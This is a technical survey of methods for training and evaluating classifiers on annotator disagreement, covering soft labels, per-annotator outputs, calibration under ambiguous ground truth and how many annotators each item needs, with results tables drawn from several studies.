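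The evidence is thin, however. Each setting had only five runs, and none of the 12 differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three methods also did worse with 50 votes than with 25. Extra votes shouldn't cause that, so chance can produce differences nearly as large as the gaps between methods. In support of the result, the difference had the same sign in all five runs for nine of the 12 comparisons.

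Training on one annotator's vote at a time works only if the vote is redrawn often. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each drawn label for five passes, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.546, and when they kept it for 50 passes, the loss rose to 0.669. Over 50 passes, the network can learn one annotator's answer as if it were the only one.

The "basins" of the title are regions of low loss in the space of the network's weights. Networks trained on single votes ended up in flatter basins, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. The steepest curvature was about 105 for random draws and 242 for soft labels. The useless network with shuffled distributions was the flattest of all, at 18, so flatness doesn't guarantee better performance on new data, although researchers often associate the two. Multipass follows a fixed order and was as flat as random draws, so random drawing alone can't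 explain the flatter basins.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh recommend multipass to developers who have the raw votes, and random draws to those who have only each label's share of the votes. Both methods use each item once per pass, whereas listing every vote as a separate training example would give more weight to items with more votes. All their results come from one dataset and one type of network, so they may not carry over to text.

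### An output for each annotator

Neither soft labels nor single votes tell the model who gave which label. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) use that information in *Dealing with Disagreements*. Their model has a shared body that reads the text and a separate output layer, or head, for each annotator. The loss for item x adds up the ordinary losses of the annotators who labelled it:

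L(x) = −Σₐ ln qₐ(yₐ | x)

where yₐ is the label from annotator a and qₐ is the prediction of that annotator's head. An item changes only the heads of the people who labelled it, but it always changes the shared body, so each head benefits from labels that other people gave.

In Lail's notation, head a estimates annotator a's personal distribution πₐ(x), whereas a soft label gives only the pool's average. This can help to tell a divided pool from a torn one without repeat labels. In a divided pool, the heads should make confident predictions that conflict, while in a torn pool each head's prediction should stay near one half. The developer can also choose the weights wₐ after training to re-average the heads for a different mix of the same annotators, which a single-output model doesn't allow.

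Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried this on seven yes-or-no tasks of detecting hate speech and emotions. The majority vote of the heads matched or beat a model trained on majority labels. The spread of the heads' predictions also tracked annotators' disagreement better than standard uncertainty estimates did.

However, each head needs enough labels from its own annotator. CIFAR-10H would require more than 2,500 heads, each learning from about 200 images. A head trained on few labels may disagree with the others because it has learned too little, in which case the spread between heads is partly epistemic. The model also has no head for an annotator who joins the pool after training.

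### The distribution as a side task

Some developers want a single answer from the model but don't want to discard the disagreement. *Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari et al., 2021) uses a model with two outputs on top of shared layers. The main output learns the single label, and an auxiliary output learns the soft label. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, and afterwards the developer can ignore the auxiliary output.

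The outputs have to be separate because the two targets conflict. A single output trained on both losses with equal weight would settle halfway between the targets, where the slope of the combined loss is zero. On the 60/40 item, that is 0.80 for A, which is neither the annotators' split nor a firm answer. With two outputs, each can reach its own target, and only the shared body is trained on both. Fornaciari and colleagues found that the auxiliary task improved performance on several language tasks. They attribute this to a softer penalty for errors on ambiguous cases, which reduces overfitting.

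A model can be trained on annotator disagreement even if each item has only one right answer. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) explicitly assumes one true label per item and uses soft labels to help the model find it. Each annotator gives a first choice, a confidence and sometimes a second choice. If an annotator is 70% confident, their first choice gets 0.7 and their second gets 0.3. If they give no second choice, the 0.3 is spread over all the other labels. The item's soft label is the average of its annotators' distributions. One version of the method first adjusts each annotator's confidence according to how often other annotators agreed with them.

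A text model trained on these soft labels reached an F1 score of 74.5, or 75.2 with the adjustment, on 3,221 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with at most three annotators each. F1 accounts for both missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 100. The model scored 73.1 when trained on single labels chosen with the help of the same confidence ratings. Soft labels also improved calibration, reducing the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.198 to 0.106. On 1,480 articles debunking COVID-19 claims, soft labels raised F1 from 69.0 to 71.1, but the adjustment lowered it to 70.4.

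Wu and colleagues report that results varied a lot between test splits, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. They also tested only on items whose annotators were confident and, if there were several, agreed with each other. The gains therefore show that training on annotators' doubt about hard items can help a model with easy ones, but not whether the model predicts disagreement correctly.

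### An output for the uncertainty itself

A developer who only needs to know how ambiguous an item is can train a model output to predict this directly. The model in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* predicts attributes of a text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food or the service, and then uses them to predict the overall rating. Five small predictors estimate each attribute, and the variance among their estimates is the model's epistemic uncertainty.

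The separate output for aleatoric uncertainty gives a number between 0 and 1 for each attribute. Its target is 1 if the annotations mark the attribute as ambiguous and 0 if they don't. The loss is cross-entropy again, so the slope is still the prediction minus the target, and the best prediction is the probability that the attribute is ambiguous. Training adds this loss, at half weight, to the losses for the attributes and the rating.

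The correlations of 0.785 when training with disagreement labels and 0.523 when training without them come from restaurant reviews. Without those labels, the output was trained on the size of the model's own errors. Removing the output and relying on other signals gave a correlation of 0.356. Training on people's labels clearly helped, but on this dataset the correlation is with the share of annotators who answered "unknown" for an attribute, and 52% of all answers were "unknown".

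An "unknown" often means that the review doesn't mention the attribute. "Been there many times" doesn't mention the food, service or noise, and the model gave it an ambiguity of 0.98. Annotators would largely agree that such a review doesn't answer the question. The correlation was highest for noise (0.83), where 76% of the answers were "unknown", and lowest for food (0.72), where 25% were. So the figure of 0.785 mostly shows that the model can detect missing information, which is easier than predicting how people will disagree about a text they all understand.

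On datasets where annotators can differ over what a text expresses, the best correlations were 0.198 for emotions and 0.463 for hate speech, compared with 0.118 and 0.271 for the strongest competing methods. The separate output still helped, but it left most of the variation in disagreement unexplained. Like entropy, a single ambiguity score leaves out which labels the dissenters would choose.

### How the methods compare

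These papers use different datasets and measures, so their numbers don't show which design is best. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) tested 14 training methods on six datasets with six measures. Training on soft labels and training on each annotator's label separately, both simple methods, did best across the measures. This fits the derivation above, since both train the model toward the same distribution.

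Kurniawan and colleagues also designed new measures based on fuzzy set theory, in which an item can belong to a category to some degree instead of entirely or not at all. One of them, a soft version of the F1 score, was among the best ways to evaluate predictions of label variation. But models trained directly on such measures did worse than models trained on ordinary soft labels or separate annotations. A developer without a special reason to model individual annotators can therefore start with the simple methods.

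### Is the distribution the correct target?

Plank argues against treating variation in labels as noise, whether in data collection, training or evaluation. Singh and colleagues make a stronger claim about training. They argue that because a classifier outputs a distribution, its target should be one too. If annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the ground truth, and the majority label is a distorted summary of it. On this view, soft labels improve models because they are correct, not because they discourage overfitting.

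To support this, they trained small networks on top of fixed, pretrained representations of texts and images, ten times with majority labels and ten times with soft labels. The datasets were ChaosNLI, 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H that they selected to cover the whole range of disagreement, and 3,700 texts labelled for politeness. The table shows the result for majority labels first, then for soft labels.

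| Dataset | Labels per item | Accuracy | KL divergence | Reduction in KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8%, 55.3% | 0.367, 0.319 | 13% |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0%, 52.0% | 0.430, 0.361 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10H selection | 50 | 78.5%, 78.1% | 0.596, 0.406 | 32% |

The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but that figure is for the images alone, and the average of the three is about 20%. Accuracy improved only on ChaosNLI and otherwise stayed about the same. Soft labels therefore brought the predictions closer to the annotators' distribution without clearly reducing accuracy.

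A lower KL divergence from the annotators' labels doesn't establish that their distribution is the correct target. Soft-label training reduces this same quantity, apart from a constant, so a lower value shows that the method did what it was designed to do. The value would also be lower if the annotators had all been careless in the same way. The accuracy gain on ChaosNLI is better evidence that soft labels are useful, but a method that only reduced overfitting could produce it too. The comparison with label smoothing in Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment is more informative, because smoothing also softens the targets but ignores how annotators labeled each image, and it did much worse at predicting their labels.

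Singh and colleagues also deny that the annotation distribution is a noisy estimate, but with 6.7 labels per item, a 60% share has a standard error of about 19 percentage points. This limits their argument in practice but doesn't refute it, because more labels would shrink the error.

A more serious objection is that, even with unlimited labels, the distribution only describes how the next annotator from this pool is likely to answer, and developers often want to predict something else. Suppose 60% of radiologists see a tumour on a certain kind of scan, and biopsies find a tumour in 90% of patients with such scans. A model that learns the radiologists' split perfectly will estimate the risk at 60%. The majority label, equivalent to an estimate of 100%, would be closer to the truth in this case, but the right target is the biopsy result.

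No test like a biopsy can settle questions of taste or offence, so the case for training on the distribution is much stronger there. But it still matters whose judgements the developer wants to predict. Singh and colleagues limit their claim to legitimate disagreement, but the loss can't separate that from other disagreement, because it gives every vote on an item the same weight, including mistakes and extra votes from a group over-represented in the pool.

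## Do models trained this way know where people disagree?

A model trained on soft labels learns to spread its probability over several labels, but it may do this on items where annotators agree and concentrate its probability on one label where they don't. Standard classifier scores don't detect this because they compare the model's output only with the majority label.

### Scoring a model against a split vote

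Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most probable label is the majority label. For the 62/25/13 sentence pair, a model that gives entailment 62% and a model that gives it 100% both count as correct, although the first matches the annotators better. In a close vote, the better prediction can even score lower. If 51 of 100 annotators choose A over B, a model that gives A 49% counts as wrong, although it is only two points off, while a model that gives A 100% counts as correct.

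Expected calibration error, the usual measure of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, can penalize a model for accurately reflecting disagreement among annotators. To compute it, researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps. A prediction usually counts as correct if it matches the majority label. Suppose 62% of annotators chose the majority label on each of 1,000 items, and a model gives that label 62% confidence every time. All 1,000 predictions count as correct, so the model appears underconfident by 38 points. A model that gives the same labels 100% confidence gets a perfect score.

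Baan and colleagues argued in 2022 that this makes calibration against the majority label unsound in theory, and demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI. They proposed comparing the model with the annotators item by item, on the shares of the labels, their ranking and their entropy. One such measure is the total variation distance:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

*Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) describes total variation distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a model predicts (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) for the 62/25/13 pair, the absolute differences add up to 0.36, and the distance is half that, 0.18. The sum without halving is called the Manhattan distance and runs from 0 to 2.

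According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, the 2025 competition on learning from disagreement used the Manhattan distance for unordered categories and the Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability has to move. If all annotators rate an item 5, a model that puts all its probability on 4 has a distance of 1, and a model that puts it all on 1 has a distance of 4. The Manhattan distance would be 2 in both cases. For the separate task of predicting each annotator's own label, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper on one of the entries, lists the error rate as the measure for categories and the average difference, relative to the length of the scale, as the measure for ratings.

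The entry by Staliūnaitė and Vlachos came much closer to the annotators than a fixed answer did, so a system can learn a good deal about how annotators divide. But these scores are averaged over items, and they can improve even if the model has learned nothing about which items people dispute. Suppose annotators unanimously choose A on half the items and split 60/40 on the rest. If a model gives A 100% on every item, its average squared distance from the annotators (the Brier score) is 0.16. Lowering that to 80% on every item halves the score to 0.08, although the model still treats every item alike.

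Entropy correlation detects the difference. For each item, researchers compute the entropy of the model's prediction and of the annotators' labels, then correlate the two across items. A correlation of 1 means the model's uncertainty rises and falls with the annotators' disagreement. The model that always gives 80% has no correlation, because its entropy never changes.

A correlation doesn't measure the level of uncertainty, however. A model whose entropy is always half the annotators' has a perfect correlation but is overconfident on every disputed item. Baan and colleagues' entropy calibration error measures this difference. In Falk and Lapesa's version, the error is positive when the model is less uncertain than the annotators and negative when it is more uncertain. Both measures use only entropy, so a distance between the model's and the annotators' label distributions is still necessary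 to check whether they favor the same labels.

### Correcting a model's confidence after training

Developers often adjust a model's confidence after training. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all of the model's scores by one number, T, before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes predictions less confident and a T below 1 makes them more confident, without changing how the model ranks the labels. Developers pick the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out items, normally using majority labels as the targets.

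Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, constructed a small example in which this backfires. Points on a plane form three clusters. All annotators give the left cluster label 0 and the right cluster label 2. In the middle cluster, 70% would choose label 1 and 30% label 2, so the majority label is always 1. They trained a small network on the majority labels and then corrected its confidence in three ways. They measured calibration error against both the majority labels and labels drawn at random from each point's label distribution.

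| Correction | Error against majority labels | Error against annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

Platt scaling adjusts each label's score separately, and histogram binning replaces each confidence with the success rate of similar predictions. All three corrections improved the network's score on the usual measure but made its confidence a worse guide to what an annotator would say. An error just under 10% is about what we would expect, because a network that is certain of label 1 in the middle cluster is 30 points overconfident there, which averages to 10 points overall if the clusters are equally large.

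This happens because T is fitted to majority labels. As in training, these labels push the probability of label 1 in the middle cluster towards 100%, this time by lowering T. Only points whose majority label isn't the network's first choice push T up. Soft labels would push the probability towards 70%. Suppose the network gives label 1 a probability of 90% and label 2 a probability of 10%, so their scores differ by ln 9, or 2.20. The fitted T of 0.62 raises the 90% to 97%. Lowering the 90% to 70% would require a T of about 2.6.

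On real labels, temperature scaling helped when fitted to majority labels, but it helped much more when fitted to label distributions. For an image network on CIFAR-10H, the error against annotators' labels fell from 4.97% to 4.29% with majority labels and to 1.51% with label distributions. For a language model on ChaosNLI, it fell from 27.8% to 10.6% with majority labels and to 3.2% with label distributions.

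Fitting T to one randomly drawn annotator label per item worked about as well as fitting it to the full distributions, and better than fitting it to the majority label of fifty annotators. On CIFAR-10H, random labels gave a T of 3.17 and an error of 1.53%, compared with 3.18 and 1.51% for the full distributions. In the three-cluster example, about 30% of the random labels in the middle cluster would be label 2, and these pull T up. Averaged over the draws, the loss from random labels equals the loss from soft labels, as it does in training. The noise hardly matters because 5,000 images are used to estimate one number. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, the error with random single labels was within 0.6 percentage points of the error with full distributions, although half of those combinations used simulated annotators.

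However, a model can be well calibrated on average and still be uncertain about the wrong items. The same T applies to every image, so fitting it can't train the network to recognize which images people dispute. Fitting T to the label distributions instead of majority labels cut the calibration error on CIFAR-10H by almost two-thirds, but the Brier score only fell from 0.112 to 0.110. Tao and colleagues also tried a version that uses no annotator disagreement and softens every majority label by the same amount, based on the network's average uncertainty. Its calibration error was 1.57%, nearly as low as with the real distributions.

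The problem also affects models that return a set of labels instead of one. In conformal prediction, a developer calibrates these sets to contain the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. According to Tao and colleagues, Stutz and colleagues found in 2023 that sets calibrated on majority labels contain annotators' labels less often than the chosen rate, by up to 10% on skin-disease images. In the middle cluster of the example above, a set containing only label 1 always includes the majority label but misses 30% of the annotators' labels.

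### Where soft labels helped

The early evidence for training on disagreement came from CIFAR-10H, where Peterson and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained on label distributions were more accurate and more robust than networks trained on single labels. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) object that such comparisons mix two effects, because new annotators both record doubt and correct mistakes in the original labels. If a digit was originally labelled 4 and most new annotators see a 9, a network may improve because its target now gives the most weight to 9, whether the target is a distribution or a single label.

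To separate the effects, Pavlovic and colleagues had 480 people relabel about 3,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, and about 2,500 artificial digits whose existing soft labels came from a model. About six people labeled each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit. The new majority label matched the original for 97% of the MNIST images but only 67% of the artificial ones. The researchers then trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels or the new soft labels. The table shows how far the predictions of one network, LeNet, were from the annotators' distributions on test images, measured by KL divergence.

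| Training labels | MNIST, disputed | MNIST, agreed | Artificial, disputed | Artificial, agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.21 | 0.18 | 1.61 | 0.53 |
| New majority | 1.66 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| New soft labels | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

The objection is partly right, since switching to the new majority labels accounts for about a third of the total improvement on disputed MNIST images and about 60% on disputed artificial digits. The rest comes from the soft labels, which didn't make predictions noticeably worse on images that annotators agreed about. Replacing the new majority labels with soft labels raised accuracy on disputed MNIST images by only 1 to 4 points.

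Networks trained on annotators' soft labels also matched human uncertainty more closely in their confidence on individual images. Pavlovic and colleagues correlated the network's confidence with the share of annotators who answered "unsure" at least once. For LeNet on MNIST, the correlation was −0.70 with soft labels and −0.47 with majority labels. On the artificial digits it was −0.68 and −0.44, but only −0.09 with the original, model-generated soft labels. Soft labels therefore need to come from people to produce this match. These correlations come from the last five of 40 passes through the data, and the mapping technique behind them normally tracks the training images, so part of the match may be memorisation. The KL results on test images are stronger evidence.

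Text models show a similar improvement from a lower starting point. In *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025) trained three language models from 2018 and 2019 to classify emotions, film reviews and hate speech. The datasets averaged about three to six annotators per item. The entropy correlation was between 0.04 and 0.08 with majority labels. Soft labels raised it to 0.38 for emotions and hate speech and 0.29 for film reviews. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, raised it only to between 0.07 and 0.22 when trained on majority labels.

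Alies and colleagues also tested whether these correlations are high enough to be useful. They flagged the 40% of items with the most uncertain predictions and checked whether annotators had disagreed on them. The soft-label models misclassified about 37% of items, compared with 44% for majority-label models and 51% for random guessing. That is an improvement, but a moderator who used such a model to find disputed comments would still misclassify more than a third of comments.

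Whether soft labels appear to help can also depend on the distance measure. On emotions, soft labels reduced the average KL divergence from 5.3 to 1.5, mainly because KL heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to a label that someone chose. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL without that penalty, rose from 0.34 to 0.38.

In 2025, Falk and Lapesa compared soft labels with a tougher alternative, an ensemble of five majority-label models. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to detect values in arguments and moral themes in Reddit posts and tweets. Soft labels raised the entropy correlation from 0.16 to 0.25 for arguments, from 0.29 to 0.41 for Reddit posts and from 0.51 to 0.54 for tweets. On Reddit posts, however, average entropy went from too low with the ensemble to too high with soft labels, and the soft-label model remained uncertain about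 posts on which annotators agreed.

The highest correlations between model uncertainty and annotator disagreement on natural images come from faces. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) used FER+, a set of small greyscale photographs, each with about ten votes across eight emotions. They trained an ensemble of five networks on majority labels and averaged the entropies of the five predictions. This average correlated at 0.66 with the share of annotators who had not chosen the most popular emotion. A single network trained on the label distributions reached 0.67.

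The result is some evidence that a model's uncertainty can follow people's disagreement, but it barely supports soft labels, since 0.67 is within the margin of error of 0.66. Soft labels did reach that level with one network instead of five. But the soft-label network's uncertainty was almost useless for telling corrupted images from clean ones. It was higher for the corrupted image 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. A model's uncertainty can therefore reflect people's doubts about familiar faces without showing when an image is unlike anything in the training data.

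### Where models missed the disagreement

Singh and Pakrashi reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (September 2026). They fine-tuned eight image networks from three families, using the original single labels for CIFAR-10 and majority labels for FER+. The correlation between a network's entropy and the annotators' entropy was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+.

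Comparing the networks with one another didn't help much in identifying the images that divided people. All eight networks gave the same label on 78% of the CIFAR-10H images that divided the annotators, compared with 93% of those on which the annotators were unanimous. The networks were unanimous while the annotators were divided on 50.4% of all CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of all FER+ images.

The networks were also confident about some images that people disagreed on. Their average confidence was above 95% on 84% of the CIFAR-10H images. The annotators' entropy on those images averaged 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.075 for the whole set. A system that sent only low-confidence images to a human reviewer would therefore decide most of the disputed ones itself.

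However, the 50.4% figure overstates the problem. Singh and Pakrashi count an image as divided if even one of its roughly 51 annotators dissented. If annotators mislabeled 2% of the time by accident, only 36% of images would get 51 matching labels, even if every image were clear. The actual share was 35.7%. Some CIFAR-10H images really are ambiguous, but this count can't separate them from images with one stray click. Most of the networks were wrong on only 8 of the 5,044 images in this group. Stray clicks also lower the correlation, because they randomly reorder the many nearly unanimous images in the ranking.

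Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, found a similar pattern in text. They compared annotators' disagreement with several signs that an item is difficult for a model, such as high entropy, conflicting predictions from different models and slow learning during training. Across 29 models, these signs correlated only weakly with disagreement on ChaosNLI, and items that were harder for the models didn't consistently produce more disagreement among people. Like Singh and Pakrashi's networks, the ChaosNLI models learned from ordinary single labels.

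*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, November 2026), a study of sexism in Arabic, is a more direct test of soft labels. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled all of its comments as sexist or not, and they split two to one on 34% of them. Bazaid and Zubiaga then trained two Arabic language models in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each annotator. They tested each model on each dialect and on all three combined.

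Learning from disagreement helped slightly on the usual measures. F1 scores hardly differed, but the average Manhattan distance from the annotators' labels across the three dialects fell from 0.51 with majority labels to 0.49 with soft labels and 0.47 with separate outputs. Most of the individual improvements were too small to rule out chance.

The averages hid a trade-off between contested and unanimous comments. Training on soft labels instead of majority labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of the eight. A model that simply became less confident about every comment would show the same pattern. Suppose it lowers the probability that a comment is sexist from 95% to 85%. The Manhattan distance to the annotators' labels falls from 0.57 to 0.37 if two of three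 annotators called the comment sexist, but rises from 0.10 to 0.30 if all three did.

The soft-label models were poor at picking out the contested comments. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, they assigned more uncertainty to the contested one 60% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained on majority labels did so 58% to 65% of the time, and a simple method based on word frequencies did so about 59% to 60% of the time. When Bazaid and Zubiaga converted the predictions into vote counts, soft-label models often predicted too many splits. One of them predicted a split vote for 56% of the Egyptian comments, although only 25% had one.

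Results from GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model, show even more clearly that a model can match annotators' votes more closely than others do and still be worse at finding contested comments. When asked how many of the three annotators would call a comment sexist, it came closer to their votes on the combined test set than any of the Arabic models. Its distance was 0.40, against 0.45 for the best Arabic model. But it ranked a contested comment above a unanimous one only 60% of the time, less often than the soft-label models did on the same comments.

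### Why the results differ

The studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. The table lists the correlations between model uncertainty and annotator disagreement. It omits minus signs where a study used confidence instead of uncertainty. The studies define both quantities slightly differently, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

| Study | Items | Labels per item | Majority or single labels | Soft labels |
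|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alies and colleagues | Emotions in text | 2.8 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Alies and colleagues | Film reviews | 5.6 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Alies and colleagues | Hate speech | 3.1 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Falk and Lapesa | Arguments | 3 to 5 | 0.16 (ensemble) | 0.25 |
| Falk and Lapesa | Reddit posts | 3 to 5 | 0.29 (ensemble) | 0.41 |
| Falk and Lapesa | Tweets | 3 to 5 | 0.51 (ensemble) | 0.54 |
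| Pavlovic and colleagues | MNIST digits | 6 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Inoshita and Ueno | Faces | 10 | 0.66 (ensemble) | 0.67 |
| Singh and Pakrashi | Faces | up to 10 | 0.41 to 0.55 | not tested |
| Singh and Pakrashi | CIFAR-10H | 51 | 0.24 to 0.35 | not tested |

Training explains part of the split. Soft labels gave a higher correlation in every row that tests them, though not always by much. Singh and Pakrashi never trained a network on divided votes, so their results criticize ordinary training, not soft labels. Inoshita and Ueno used the same faces. When Singh and Pakrashi averaged the entropies of their eight networks, the correlation on FER+ rose to 0.57, not far from the 0.66 that Inoshita and Ueno present as a success. Inoshita and Ueno also used a different kind of network and a different measure of disagreement, which may explain the rest of the split.

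The task probably matters more. A digit or a face is ambiguous mostly because of features in the picture, which a network can detect. People disagree about sexism partly because their standards differ, and some of the comments were sexist only in the context of a video that the models never received. Falk and Lapesa's results fit this explanation. Features of the text, such as its complexity, sentiment and irony, predicted 3% of the variation in annotators' entropy for arguments, 10% for Reddit posts and 18% for tweets, and the soft-label model's entropy correlation rose in the same order. Three datasets can't establish a rule, but it makes sense that a model predicts disagreement better when more of the causes of that disagreement are visible in the item.

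The correlation also depends on how much ambiguity varies within a dataset. FER+ ranges from obvious smiles to faces that annotators label in several different ways, so a model has large differences to detect. Most CIFAR-10H images are clear, so much of the ranking depends on differences of one or two votes.

The number of labels per item has a less straightforward effect. With few labels, chance hides much of the disagreement. If 20% of a large pool would disagree with the majority on a yes-or-no item, three random annotators will be unanimous 52% of the time, so even a model that predicted the pool's distribution exactly couldn't achieve a perfect correlation with the recorded votes. This may lower the scores in Alies and colleagues' experiments. But CIFAR-10H has by far the most labels per image and the lowest correlations of any image set in the table, so extra labels can't make up for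 a lack of ambiguous items or for training that doesn't use the votes.

Sampling noise is also a weak explanation for the Arabic results. The same three people labelled every comment in a dialect, so a split vote didn't depend on which annotators happened to see the comment. They repeated their earlier label 93% of the time on 96 comments that they saw twice. A shortage of training data can't fully explain the results either. The models had about 1,500 comments per dialect, or 4,600 when the dialects were combined, while Pavlovic and colleagues' networks learned to reflect annotators' doubts from about 2,100 digits. More annotators would give the Arabic models a finer target than the four vote shares possible with three annotators, but the models would still lack the video.

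## How many annotators does each item need, and what does that cost?

Most benchmarks collect three to five labels per item, according to Kohli. That is often enough to find the majority label, but it makes disputed items look clearer than they are.

### Why few labels understate disagreement

Suppose a large pool splits evenly between two labels, so the item's true entropy is 1 bit. Three random annotators all agree a quarter of the time, giving a measured entropy of zero. Otherwise they split two to one, giving 0.92 bits, so the average is 0.75 × 0.92, or 0.69 bits. With five annotators, the chances of a 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 vote are 1/16, 5/16 and 10/16, and the entropies are 0, 0.72 and 0.97 bits, so the average is 0.83 bits.

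This item's true split is already as even as possible, so errors in the vote can only understate the disagreement. On other items, some votes overstate it, but the average is still too low. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) explains that the vote shares are right on average, but entropy is a concave function of them. An error that makes the vote too lopsided therefore lowers the measured entropy more than an equal error in the other direction raises it. The table shows the average measured entropy, in bits, for three items.

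| Annotators | 50/50 item | 80/20 item | 95/5 item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Whole pool | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.29 |

The shortfall is proportionally largest where dissent is rare. For the 95/5 item, the entropy estimated from three annotators' labels is on average less than half the true value, because all three agree 86% of the time.

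The standard remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds a fixed amount to the measured entropy:

corrected H = measured H + (K − 1) / (2n ln 2)

Here K is the number of possible labels and n is the number of annotators. With two labels, the correction is 0.24 bits for three annotators and 0.04 bits for 20. With 20 annotators, the correction brings all three averages in the table to within 0.01 bits of the true values.

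The correction is much less reliable with three annotators. It raises the 95/5 item's average from 0.13 to 0.37 bits, above the true 0.29, and it gives 0.24 bits to an item on which the whole pool agrees. A two-to-one vote comes out at 1.16 bits, although the maximum for two labels is 1 bit. The version in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) counts only the labels that occur, so unanimous votes stay at zero, even when three annotators happen to agree on an item that evenly splits the pool. A more exact formula would need the pool's true shares, which the researcher is trying to find out.

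The correction also can't help to rank items when they all have the same number of annotators and possible labels, because it adds the same amount to each item's entropy and leaves the entropy correlation unchanged. It matters more when the number of annotators varies, since an item with 20 annotators tends to look more ambiguous than an equally disputed item with three.

Tasks with many possible labels need more annotators. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) reports that if the number of annotators grows only in proportion to the number of labels, the worst-case error never shrinks to zero, with or without the correction. More elaborate estimators can do better. When Arora and colleagues used one to repeat a study of how nouns' grammatical gender relates to the adjectives around them, the measured effect fell by nearly half. But they worked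 with thousands of different words, so their ranking of estimators may not hold for two or three labels.

### How many annotators a model needs

Label smoothing would be a free alternative to collecting more labels. In May 2026, Kohli compared it with soft labels from all 100 ChaosNLI annotators. Kohli trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a text model with 86 million parameters, on 2,179 sentence pairs and tested it on 467 others. Smoothing at a strength of 0.3 spreads 30% of the probability evenly over the three labels, so the majority label gets 80% and the other two get 10% each. The table shows three of the five smoothing strengths tested.

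| Training target | Accuracy | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 76.9% | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, 0.05 | 76.5% | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothing, 0.2 | 76.4% | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothing, 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Soft label | 77.8% | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Smoothing brought the predictions closer to the annotators' labels on average, but no smoothing strength raised the entropy correlation above 0.489. Smoothed targets all have the same entropy, so they give the model no information about which pairs people dispute. Wang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that smoothing and temperature scaling could capture human disagreement without extra labels. According to Kohli, they mainly measured distances between distributions, which smoothing reduces, and this may explain their conclusion.

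The average distance also obscures a trade-off between disputed and clear pairs. Kohli divided the test pairs into thirds by the entropy of the annotators' labels. On the most disputed third, smoothing at 0.5 did slightly better than soft labels, with a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167. On the clearest third, smoothing did far worse, at 0.265 against 0.121.

The advantage of soft labels held up in several further tests. With RoBERTa-large, a bigger model, the entropy correlation was 0.615 for soft labels and at most 0.366 for smoothing. When Kohli trained DeBERTa on 80 of the annotators and compared it with the other 20, the correlations were 0.577 and 0.417. But those 20 had passed the same screening as the rest, so the test provides little evidence about a different pool.

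Kohli then built soft labels from random subsets of the 100 annotators. In the table, "gain" is the share of the improvement from majority labels to 100-annotator soft labels.

| Annotators per pair | KL divergence | Gain | Entropy correlation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
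| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
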